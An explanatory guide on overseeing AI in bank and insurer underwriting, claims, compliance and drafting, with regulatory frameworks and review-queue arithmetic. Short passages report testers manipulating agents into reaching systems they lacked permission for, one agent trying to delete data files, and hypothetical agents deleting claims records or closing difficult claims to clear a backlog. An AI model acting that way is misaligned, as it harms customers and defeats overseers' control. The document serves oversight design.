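# AI in Underwriting, Claims, Compliance and Financial Drafting: What Oversight Banks and Insurers Need

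## How banks and insurers use AI

Banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to lend to or insure, set prices, handle claims, watch for financial crime and write documents. Lenders were scoring applicants statistically long before anyone called it AI. Newer software can turn a folder of documents into a usable summary, or carry out several steps of a job with little help. Errors can deprive customers of credit, cover or money, and can put the firm in breach of the law. Firms therefore need human oversight, which means having people who can set limits on these systems, check them, overrule them and stop them.

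### The work

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. A bank's underwriter wants to know whether the borrower will repay, while an insurer's wants to know how likely a claim is and how large it would be.

Pricing turns that estimate of risk into an interest rate or a premium that also covers the firm's costs and margin. For a credit card or a car policy, the firm often underwrites and prices in a single step, from the same data, within seconds.

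Claims handling starts when a policyholder reports a loss. The insurer checks whether the policy covers it, establishes what happened and what it cost, looks for signs of fraud, and then pays, negotiates or refuses. An employee called an adjuster does most of this work.

Compliance checks keep the firm within the law. To catch money laundering, a bank verifies who its customers are and monitors their transactions for suspicious patterns. It also compares customers and payees with official lists of people and companies that sanctions bar it from dealing with. Conduct checks cover the firm's own behaviour, such as whether an advertisement misleads its audience.

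Financial drafting covers the documents this work depends on, such as memos arguing for a loan, proposals to corporate clients and reports to investors. Readers tend to trust the figures in these documents, so if the person who could catch a wrong number misses it, others may keep passing it on.

### Three kinds of AI and how each fails

In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic, an analyst at the insurance rating agency AM Best, gave US insurance regulators a simple way to classify AI systems by what they produce, according to draft minutes from the regulators' national association, the NAIC (2026). Each type of system fails in different ways.

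Predictive AI uses data to score, rank, classify or flag cases, as in credit scoring. A wrong score looks the same as a right one, so a firm usually finds a fault only by comparing many scores with what later happened to the customers. An accurate system can also become less accurate as customers or the economy change, which is called drift.

Generative AI produces new text or other content, such as a summary of a medical report or a draft letter. Its characteristic failure is to state false information as confidently as true information. For example, a summary might give a diagnosis that does not appear in the medical report. A reader can catch this error by checking the source document, which is easier than auditing a score, but readers may skip that check.

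An AI agent works through several steps towards a goal and can use tools or change records. The failure here is a wrong action that leads to others. For example, an agent that misreads a policy's renewal date might mark the cover as lapsed, close the open claim and send the customer a refusal, with each step reasonable given the one before. Imsirovic argued that such errors can spread through a workflow before anyone can intervene. An agent can also have the two older faults, since it may act on a bad score or an invented fact.

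A simple statistical model that rejects mortgage applicants can do far more harm than an agent that books meeting rooms, so these three labels don't show how much is at stake. Imsirovic warned the regulators against reading them as a ranking of risk.

### A loan application, step by step

For example, a bakery asks its bank for £60,000 to buy an oven and sends in its accounts, some bank statements and a tax return.

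First, a person or a system extracts turnover, debts and cash balances from the documents and enters them into fields. Some banks now use generative AI for this. Predictive AI then flags anything odd in the identity, sanctions and fraud checks, and a predictive model scores the bakery's chance of default. A generative system may write the credit narrative, a few pages that describe the business and set out the case for and against lending, and may add a recommendation. A credit officer approves the loan, changes its terms or refuses it, and a system may draft the letter telling the baker the decision.

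A medium-sized regional bank already uses an "AI Approver Assistant" to extract the data, write the narrative and look for risks in loans to small businesses. The case appears in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and collected examples from firms without naming them. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. Credit approvers rated over 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, and on the bank's test cases the system matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud.

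Accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%", so up to one item in five could be wrong. That error rate is acceptable for a first draft but far too high for a lending decision. The tool is safe only to the extent that the approver checks the figures against the accounts, and the 15 minutes include that check only if the approver does it.

Banks also monitor loans like the bakery's after paying out the money. A large regional bank in the same collection uses machine learning to spot small businesses whose cash flow is deteriorating. In 2022 the system identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. More than 80% of the borrowers it identified as at risk avoided default after the bank stepped in. These results are hard to judge because the FSB gives no comparison group and no count of false positives, meaning healthy borrowers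 flagged as at risk. Some of the borrowers who avoided default may never have been in danger.

For smaller sums, an AI system may decide the application itself instead of advising a credit officer. The FSB describes several banks that use predictive models to approve or decline requests for new credit or a higher limit, mainly for credit cards and car loans.

### An insurance claim, step by step

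Now take a driver who reports a collision through an insurer's app, with four photographs and a paragraph of explanation.

A system extracts the date, the place and the other vehicle's registration. Image-recognition software may estimate the damage. A predictive model sorts the claim by likely cost and complexity, and another scores it for fraud. A low fraud score can lead to quick payment, while a high one can send the claim to an investigator and leave the driver waiting for weeks. If the case goes to an adjuster, generative AI may condense the file, including any medical reports, into a page and suggest a settlement figure. The adjuster then decides, and a generative system may draft the message to the driver.

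An insurer could let an agent handle a whole claim, from routing it to settling the amount and issuing the payment. Imsirovic put such agents, and those that make underwriting decisions, in the category that needs the strictest controls. Insurers mostly tell him about a more modest use, summaries that help adjusters get through a file.

### How far each use has gone

The newest broad figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution, however, that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys.

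Generative AI now accounts for 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. Two years earlier, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two categories do not match exactly, but generative AI's share has clearly grown.

Most of these systems have little direct contact with customers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from the same survey that operations and IT account for about 31% of systems and no other area for more than 11%. Firms rated about 7% of their systems as high in materiality, a measure of a system's importance based on its purpose and how much depends on its output, down from 16% in 2024. The number of such systems still rose, because the total number of systems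 grew faster than the share fell. Almost half the firms reported ten systems or fewer, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of the total. The number of systems is a poor guide to their effect, since a single credit model may score every applicant a bank has.

Figures for particular uses are older. Solicitors Journal quotes a breakdown from the 2024 survey, the source of the 75% headline figure. It shows that 16% of firms used AI to assess credit risk and another 19% planned to, while 33% used it against fraud and 20% against money laundering. The lower use in credit assessment fits the FSB's June 2026 account, which found that banks were quick to adopt AI in operations and risk management but more cautious about core financial decisions. Among insurers, the FSB found growing use in claims, fraud detection and underwriting, with large differences between countries.

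The FSB also describes how firms use AI for compliance and drafting. Some large asset managers use it to review marketing material before it goes out, and some medium and large firms use generative AI to write up money-laundering investigations. At one large international bank, an agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped develop three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the FSB says only that the agent contributed to the fall. A global bank piloted a system that helps its corporate relationship managers research clients and write proposals, and preparation time fell by about half.

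The evidence on agents seems to conflict. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full UK survey have deployed agents. Imsirovic told the US regulators two months earlier that insurers' agents were mostly in early pilots, doing low-stakes jobs such as answering common questions.

Much of the gap comes from what each source counted. The UK figure includes any firm with at least one agent of any type, and the most common types were office-productivity and coding agents. Only 2% of respondents, about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. Imsirovic was describing only insurers and relied on conversations, because AM Best has no formal process for collecting such data. The two accounts still disagree somewhat, because 46% of the UK respondents had agents that execute actions within fixed rules, which is more than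 a pilot. The most useful finding for anyone who oversees lending or claims is that no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the sensitive tasks listed, which included initiating payments and approving customer outcomes.

### Assistance and decisions

Insurers typically tell Imsirovic that they do not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. He finds that the underwriting tools mostly turn unstructured documents into structured data. Firms are right to treat this kind of assistance differently from a system that accepts or refuses people, although the distinction is less clear than it sounds.

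In one of the FSB's cases, a large international insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month from its sales side for a preliminary view of a possible customer. Underwriters used to prepare each assessment by hand, which took a day for simple cases and two or three for complex ones. Now a system analyses the email and drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it. Salespeople use these assessments to choose which insurer to approach, so if a draft wrongly makes someone look expensive to insure, they may take that person elsewhere before any application exists. There would then be no refusal to appeal against, and probably no record of the error.

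A claims adjuster who reads only an AI system's summary of a file can consider only what the summary includes. If it leaves out the one page in the medical file that supports the claim, the system is the source of the resulting error, even though a person made the decision. Anyone who classifies a system as "assistance" should ask what other material the person making the decision sees, and whether they have time to read it.

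### Why errors here matter

An error can mean that a customer is refused a loan, pays too high a premium, or has a bank account frozen over a mistaken match with a sanctions list. People often need the money or cover by a certain date, so a correction two months later may be little help to, for example, a baker who needs money to replace a failed oven.

The firm has legal duties at most of these points, whether or not it uses AI. Solicitors Journal predicts that enforcement in the UK will come from breaches of existing rules, because UK regulators have chosen not to write a separate regime for AI. US credit law entitles applicants to reasons when a lender refuses them credit, and these are hard to give if the lender cannot explain its own model.

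A faulty model misjudges every case of the same type until someone notices, so it can affect many more cases than one careless underwriter would. The fault may also affect more than one firm. Wraight reports that outside companies supply 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of the high-materiality ones, and Imsirovic points out that when many insurers rely on the same supplier, one weakness can affect them all at once.

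AI errors also differ in whether a firm can undo them. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada insurance regulator at the August meeting, compared a chatbot that gives a customer false information, which an employee can correct, with an agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage, which might put the company out of business. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes similar behavior in a case from the FSB's final report, in which a large life insurer's testers manipulated AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

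Wrong refusals are hard to undo partly because the bank doesn't find out about them. It learns of a bad loan when the borrower defaults, but if it turns away someone who would have repaid, there is no loan to reveal the mistake. The FSB warns that biased outcomes can generate new data that shapes later decisions. Lending is an obvious place for this to happen, because a model that wrongly refuses a group of applicants leaves the bank without the repayment records that would show the error.

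## Sorting uses by risk and choosing a form of oversight

A firm with a hundred AI systems cannot watch them all as closely as it watches one that refuses mortgage applications, so it has to decide where to focus. The usual method is to list every use of AI, rate each by the harm it could do, and choose a form of human oversight to match. The FSB's final report of October 2026 takes the same approach. DIGIT's 12 voluntary practices include human supervision "proportionate to the risks, complexity and autonomy" of each application.

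### Listing every use

An AI inventory records every place where the firm uses AI. It should have a separate entry for each use, not each piece of software, because the same software can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. For example, an insurer might license one language model to summarise medical records for claims adjusters, summarise them for life underwriters, and edit the staff newsletter. Those uses need three entries, and they will get different ratings.

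Each entry needs at least five facts:

- **The decision.** What the output feeds into, and who relies on it.
- **Autonomy.** What the system can do before a person approves anything.
- **Data.** What the developers trained it on, and what it reads in daily use.
- **Vendor.** Who supplies the model, the data or the product, and who can change it.
- **Owner.** A named person who answers for the use and has the authority to stop it.

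The FSB suggested a longer list in the June 2026 draft of its report. Two of its additions are especially useful: prohibited uses, and which systems depend on each other. The entry for the claims summariser, for example, could rule out refusing a claim on the summary alone. And if an agent acts on a fraud score, anyone who changes the scoring model needs to know that the agent exists.

Some large international banks keep all this in dedicated software that tracks approvals and unresolved problems, while some banks with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is probably enough for the many UK firms that reported ten systems or fewer. Keeping a single list matters more than the choice of software, and the law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) also recommends one. If each department keeps its own list, the firm may not notice that several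 departments rely on the same vendor.

Agents need extra fields in the inventory. Banks that use agents record which tools each one can reach and what limits apply to it. Some banks reuse the same agent in several jobs. The more advanced of these banks "certify" the agent, which means that they review it once, approve it for a defined range of work and record that range in the inventory.

Inventories tend to miss AI that nobody formally bought. A vendor may add a summary button to claims software in a routine update, or an employee may paste a loan file into a public chatbot. The FSB calls such unapproved use "shadow AI" and advises firms to monitor for it. Firms will probably find more of it by asking adjusters and credit officers what they use than by asking the IT department what it has installed.

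### The US test: exposure and purpose

In April 2026 the three US federal bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

Under SR 26-2, exposure and purpose determine a model's materiality. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output. The bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Models whose purpose is to help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.

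Either exposure or purpose can make a model material. A model that scores every credit-card applicant has high exposure. A model that looks for money laundering might not affect any loans, but its purpose makes it material because the law requires the bank to monitor transactions. A model that predicts queues in branches has low exposure and a less important purpose. The bank may only need to keep such a model on its list, check its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

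The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is more complex, rests on more assumptions or uses weaker data. Materiality and inherent risk together determine the overall model risk. A sound model can still be high-risk if the bank misuses it. For example, a credit score built on data from salaried employees might predict their defaults well but be of very little use for assessing a bakery.

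This test measures risk mainly to the bank. The regulators define model risk as "adverse financial consequences", and exposure is about the bank's own business decisions. A model used to decide 300 small emergency loans a year affects a tiny portfolio, so it could score low on exposure even though a wrong refusal might be a disaster for the applicant. A firm that uses the test should add a question about how badly an error could hurt one customer.

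SR 26-2 also has limited force. The regulators say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for not following it. They add in a footnote, however, that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with unusually complex or widespread models may need it too.

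### The gap for generative AI and agents

Regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents from SR 26-2 as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, including machine-learning credit scores. If the bakery from the previous section applied for credit at a large US bank, the guidance would cover the model that scores the bakery's chance of default but not the system that writes the credit narrative, even though the credit officer may rely on the narrative just as much.

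The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank therefore can't assume that its model inventory can also serve as an AI inventory.

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve has argued for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI, and there is a good case for it. If a bank had to put a tool that summarises meeting notes through the same checks as a credit model, the checks could cost more than any error they prevented, and staff might turn to unapproved tools instead. The methods in SR 26-2 are also poorly suited to generative AI. A bank can check a default score against who later defaulted, but it can't check a summary the same way because there is no single correct summary.

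The opposing complaint is that the exclusion leaves banks without guidance on the systems they understand least. SR 26-2 says only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. But regulators can still act against unsafe practices, so a bank could face action over a generative system without having been told what safe practice is.

The complaint is the stronger argument. The need for lighter oversight of low-risk uses is a reason to sort systems by risk, which SR 26-2 already does through its materiality test. Under that test, the tool for meeting notes would need very little attention. Excluding a whole technology also removes guidance for its riskiest uses, such as an agent that changes customers' credit limits. The regulators reasonably worry that detailed rules would soon go out of date, but exposure and purpose are general enough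 to apply to any kind of system.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future", but gave no date. Such a request collects comments and sets no expectations for banks, so it cannot fill the gap in guidance by itself. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which leaves national banks with less specific advice on that older technology too.

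For now, a US bank can voluntarily apply the materiality test to its generative systems and agents, and draw on the FSB's advice for the rest. Bowman is connected to both sets of advice. A July 2026 letter from GFMA (2026), a financial trade association, addresses her as chair of the FSB committee on supervisory cooperation, whose AI workstream was consulting on the sound practices.

### AM Best's five factors

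Insurers can assess any type of AI with a method from Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates a system on five factors: how important the decision is, how autonomous the system is, how well people can explain its output, how quickly the system changes, and how much the firm depends on vendors.

The system's autonomy and the importance of the decision largely determine how much harm an error can do. The other three factors affect how hard the error is to find and fix. An incorrect premium is harder to spot if nobody can explain how it was set. A system that its vendor updates every month may no longer behave as it did when the insurer tested it. An insurer that depends on a vendor may also have to wait for it to repair a fault.

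Averaging the scores for each factor can hide the worst risks. Suppose an insurer scores a claims-paying agent on five factors, from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). The agent gets 3 for the importance of the decision and 3 for autonomy. It gets 1 on each of the other three because the insurer built it in-house, rarely changes it and can trace every step. The average is 1.8, below the middle of the scale, even though the agent can deny claims without human approval. It is safer to let the importance of the decision and the autonomy set a minimum rating, and let the other factors only raise it.

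The FSB's June draft gives another reason not to rely on a single score. It separates materiality, meaning how important a use is to the firm's survival, critical operations and legal duties, from risk, meaning the harm the use could cause. An agent with a trivial job but access to a lot of customer data could do great damage if it acted outside its limits. It would be low in materiality and high in risk, and the higher of the two should determine how closely people watch it.

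### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some banking and insurance uses of AI as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those for detecting financial fraud. It also includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The list does not include car insurance, home insurance or claims handling. The credit category covers "natural persons", which excludes loans to limited companies but may include a loan to a baker who trades as an individual. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which credit scoring normally does.

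If the EU lists a use of AI as high-risk, a lender or insurer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The listing doesn't depend on the size of the portfolio, so a use that a bank rates as immaterial under the US test can still be high-risk in the EU.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's "digital omnibus" package proposed a delay, with 2 December 2027 as the latest start date for the uses on this list. A firm should take the date from the current legal text and, until it has confirmed a later date there, plan as though the duties already apply.

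An unlisted use can still be dangerous. An AI agent that refuses car-insurance claims is outside these finance categories, but most people would want it watched more closely than many systems inside them. A firm must treat the listed uses as high-risk, and it still has to rate all its other uses.

### Six forms of oversight

Once a firm has rated a use by risk, it has to decide how people will oversee it. The FSB's June draft describes six common forms of oversight, and most serious uses need more than one.

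**Human-in-the-loop** means that a person approves every decision before it takes effect. The FSB suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. It is expensive. The insurer mentioned earlier receives 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view of a customer. If a proper check took ten minutes per draft, checking them all would take about 670 hours a month, which is full-time work for four or five people. One full-time reviewer would have about two minutes per draft. This form of oversight also depends on reviewers noticing errors, which they often fail to do.

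**Human-on-the-loop** means the system decides, and a person steps in periodically or when alerted. For example, a chatbot may answer routine questions and pass a customer to an employee when it detects frustration. A common trigger is a low confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. This trigger misses errors the system makes with a high confidence score, so people should also check a random sample of the cases that raised no alert.

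**AI-in-the-loop** means that a second AI system helps people monitor the first by watching it and raising alerts. Firms may need this when they have more AI activity than people can follow. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. However, if both systems are built on the same underlying model, they may miss the same errors. A firm should test the monitor with known errors before relying on it, and decide who will answer its alerts, including at night.

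**Human-in-command** means that people decide how much freedom a system has, set its limits and manage its overall effect, without approving each decision. According to The Asian Banker, the draft suggests this form for agents because reviewing every decision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. How well it works depends on how specific the limits are. For example, software can enforce "The agent may settle windscreen claims up to £500" and an auditor can check it, but "The agent must act responsibly" is too vague to enforce or check.

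**A kill switch** lets people halt a system or reduce what it can do. The FSB includes gradual versions, in which employees take work back from the system. A firm that cannot do the work by hand will hesitate to use the switch, so it needs enough trained staff to take over the urgent cases. Stopping a system doesn't reverse what it has already done. An insurer that halts a faulty claims agent on Friday still has to find and correct the agent's wrong refusals from earlier that week.

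**Contestability** means that people can appeal an AI system's output and have it corrected, as when a customer challenges a loan refusal they suspect was biased. Appeals can reveal errors that the firm's own checks missed. But they come after the harm, and they help only customers who know that a decision was made and have the time and confidence to dispute it. Firms should not treat contestability as the main safeguard for a system that makes important decisions.

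The final report in October put more weight on human approval than the draft had. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB wants more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

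This was a sensible change because an agent may miss limits that an experienced employee would understand without being told. An agent instructed to clear a backlog of claims, for example, might close the difficult ones. Triggers also make human-in-command more practical for agents, since people set the limits in advance and then give individual approval only for actions that go beyond them.

### Four systems, rated

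Suppose an insurer has four AI systems to sort by risk. A research assistant answers employees' questions about markets and regulations. A summariser condenses medical records for claims adjusters. An amendment system changes car policies when customers ask, for example by updating an address or removing a driver. A claims agent assesses small claims, then pays or refuses them. The ratings below are illustrative and start from the importance of the decision and the system's autonomy.

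| System | Importance of the decision | Autonomy | Rating | Main oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Low | Low | Low | Human-on-the-loop, with spot checks |
| Medical-record summariser | High | Low | Medium to high | Human-in-the-loop, with the full record at hand |
| Policy amendments | Medium | High | Medium to high | Human-on-the-loop, with approval for changes that reduce cover |
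| Claims-paying agent | High | High | Highest | Human-in-command, with approval for refusals and larger payments, a kill switch and appeals |

The research assistant's low risk rating applies only while it is used for research. If the insurer connects it to customer files to improve its answers, customer data could be leaked or misused, so the rating should rise even though the assistant informs the same decisions. The rating should rise again if underwriters start asking it whether to accept particular applicants.

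Although the summariser takes no action, it needs closer oversight than the research assistant because what it leaves out can decide a claim. Besides approving the claim decision, someone has to compare summaries with the records, at least for every refusal and for a sample of the rest. If life underwriters use the same software, the insurer needs a separate entry for that use and has to check it against the EU list. The insurer might argue that the tool is exempt because it only prepares material for a human assessment, but the exemption would not apply if the summary amounts to a profile of the applicant's health.

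A mistake in a policy amendment may go unnoticed until it matters. If the system removes the wrong driver in March, the family may find out in September, after an accident. This risk is easy to underrate because each amendment is small and an employee can reverse it. The insurer can let routine changes through and require a person to approve any change that removes a driver or reduces cover. It should also send the customer a plain confirmation of every change, so that the person most likely to spot a mistake can do so while it is still easy to fix.

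Having a person approve every payment by the claims agent would be safest, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent pay small, clear claims within a fixed limit and send everything else to an adjuster, including every refusal. Refusals need this review because a wrong one harms the customer, who may not complain, while the insurer's loss from a wrong payment is known and limited. The FSB's draft also suggests not giving agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction. An insurer might start with that control and loosen it once it has a record of the agent's errors.

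The person who rates a system's risk should not be the one who wants to launch it, because a lower rating usually means less work and an earlier start. SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. The reviewer should be able to raise a rating even if the project team disagrees.

Ratings also go out of date. The FSB advises firms to repeat the assessment at regular intervals and after events such as an incident, a fall in performance or a decision to use the system in more critical work. A vendor's update or a new connection to customer data should also prompt a reassessment. Firms often start with a minor use and expand it as they grow comfortable, so an insurer that raises its claims agent's limit from £500 to £5,000 should rate the agent again before the new limit takes effect.

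## Making human review catch errors

Many of the controls in the previous section depend on a person noticing when an AI system's output is wrong. People often miss errors, even when checking is their whole job. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that just including a person in a decision is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. A human check reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. A firm can measure both numbers and organise the work to improve them.

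### Ability, authority and incentive

In its June draft, the FSB calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A reviewer who lacks any one of these will let errors through.

To be able to catch errors in an AI-written narrative about the bakery's loan, the credit officer needs the accounts to hand, the skill and time to read them, and knowledge of the mistakes the system tends to make. The FSB advises firms to design for this, and to ask whether a vendor's system allows proper oversight before buying it. An officer who has not worked through a set of accounts unaided for three years may no longer spot a bad analysis. DIGIT notes that the FSB's final report lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI.

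Authority means that the officer can change the result. Many firms formally grant this authority but make it awkward to use. If accepting the recommendation takes one click while rejecting it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, most busy people will accept it.

Incentive is the easiest of the three to get wrong. An adjuster with a target of 80 files a day is worse off for reading carefully. Blame can also push employees to agree with the system, because they have to explain themselves if they overrule it and are wrong, but can point to the system if they agreed with it. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also recommends that the people who monitor a system after launch not be its designers.

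### What experiments have found

The most relevant experiment for lenders, conducted in Italy and Germany in 2023, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To imitate borrowing, each applicant received a small amount of money, saw it triple and decided how much to send back to the lender. To imitate a job, each did as many sums as possible in five minutes. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality alongside age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.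 The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

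The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants also overrode its suggestions to suit their own preferences, and before the test both Germans and Italians had tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

These reviewers had full authority to disagree, and the warning and the breakdown of grades gave them some ability to see the problem, but they had little incentive to act on it. The bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers repaid, and nothing for choosing fairly. The generic lending model was also more accurate, at 92% against 85% by the researchers' figures. The researchers had no separate test set, however, and say they may have overestimated how well the models would generalise. In later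 interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to replace or reject the AI's output.

The experiment was a game with stakes of a few euros, and it measured bias. A credit officer who accepts a biased score might still notice a wrong turnover figure. But the finding should worry any lender that relies on its staff to correct a model's bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines on overriding the model and data on their own performance.

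A newer experiment on hiring supports this. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with racially biased simulated AI systems. People's decisions mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, which is a useful reduction for a short exercise but leaves most of the bias in place.

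*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, though it is older. It pooled the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so it probably now outperforms people on more tasks. On those tasks, reviewers need to be careful about what they change as well as what they accept.

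There is little direct evidence on working loan officers, underwriters and claims staff. *Crediting humans*, a study of automation in consumer lending, reports that there is little empirical evidence on the real-world conditions that affect decisions shared between people and automated systems. A bank therefore has to measure how often its own credit officers catch errors, because it can't look up a typical rate.

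### Why people miss rare errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and even conscientious people have it. Checking takes effort, and if the last 50 outputs were right, it seems reasonable to skim the next one. Generative AI makes this worse because its mistakes don't come with the misspelled names and unfinished sentences that alert a reviewer to a careless colleague's work.

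Signal detection theory helps explain why reviewers miss errors. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker applied it to AI oversight in a 2024 paper that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites. The theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from how much doubt the reviewer needs before objecting. Training and better evidence improve that ability, while the amount of doubt needed depends partly on what the reviewer expects to find.

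Improving a bank's or insurer's AI system can weaken the human check on it, because reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it also affects people who search X-rays of luggage for weapons. If 5% of cases are wrong, a reviewer who handles 20 cases an hour comes across an error about once an hour, and an odd figure looks like a probable mistake. At an error rate of 0.5%, that happens about once in ten hours, and the reviewer is more likely to assume that the same figure has a good explanation.

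### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose an insurer's system produces 1,000 claim assessments a day, 5% of them wrong, and a person checks every assessment. If reviewers catch 60% of the 50 errors, they correct 30 and miss 20. At three minutes a case, the checking takes 50 staff hours a day, or seven to eight people working full time.

Now suppose the insurer improves the system until only 0.5% of assessments are wrong. The table shows the results if reviewers stay as alert as before, and if their detection rate halves because errors have become rare. The halving is an illustrative assumption, and the real fall could be smaller or larger.

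| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors a day | Corrected | Missed | Review hours per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 33 |

Customers are much better off with the improved system even if reviewers become less alert, because 3.5 errors a day get through instead of 20. Even with no review, the improved system would let through only five. The review has become poor value, since the insurer still pays for 50 hours of it a day and, in the last row, gets an average of 1.5 corrections a day.

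The table also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers add. Suppose they wrongly change 2% of the correct assessments. With the original system, they would add 19 errors a day, so review would still help, but much less than it seems to. With the improved system and the less alert reviewers, they would add about 20 errors a day and remove 1.5. The insurer would have about 23 errors a day, compared with five without review.

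Review reduces errors when p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct outputs that they spoil. With the original system, reviewers can spoil up to about 3% of correct outputs before review adds more errors than it removes. In the last row of the table, the limit is about 0.15%, or three in 2,000.

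This formula counts every error equally, but a firm shouldn't, because wrong refusals usually do more harm than wrong payments. An insurer may sensibly accept several small reviewer mistakes to prevent one serious wrong refusal. It should apply the formula separately to refusals and payments, since the answer may be to review all refusals and few payments.

### Ways to organise the check

Instead of spending 50 hours reviewing every case for three minutes, the insurer could send reviewers only the cases with the lowest confidence scores. The FSB's draft mentions these scores as one way to guard against automation bias. Suppose the 200 least confident assessments contain 35 of the day's 50 errors. Reviewing each one for 12 minutes would take 40 hours. If the extra time raises the detection rate to 80%, reviewers would catch 28 errors, almost as many as they caught by checking everything. More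 than one in six of these cases would contain an error, which also helps reviewers stay alert.

In the remaining ten hours, reviewers can check 50 of the other cases, chosen at random, just as carefully. These checks will catch few errors, but over a month they cover about 1,000 cases and show whether the confidence scores predict accuracy. If the scores had nothing to do with accuracy, the 200 cases would contain only about ten errors, and reviewers would catch eight. An insurer should test the scores on its own claims before routing cases this way.

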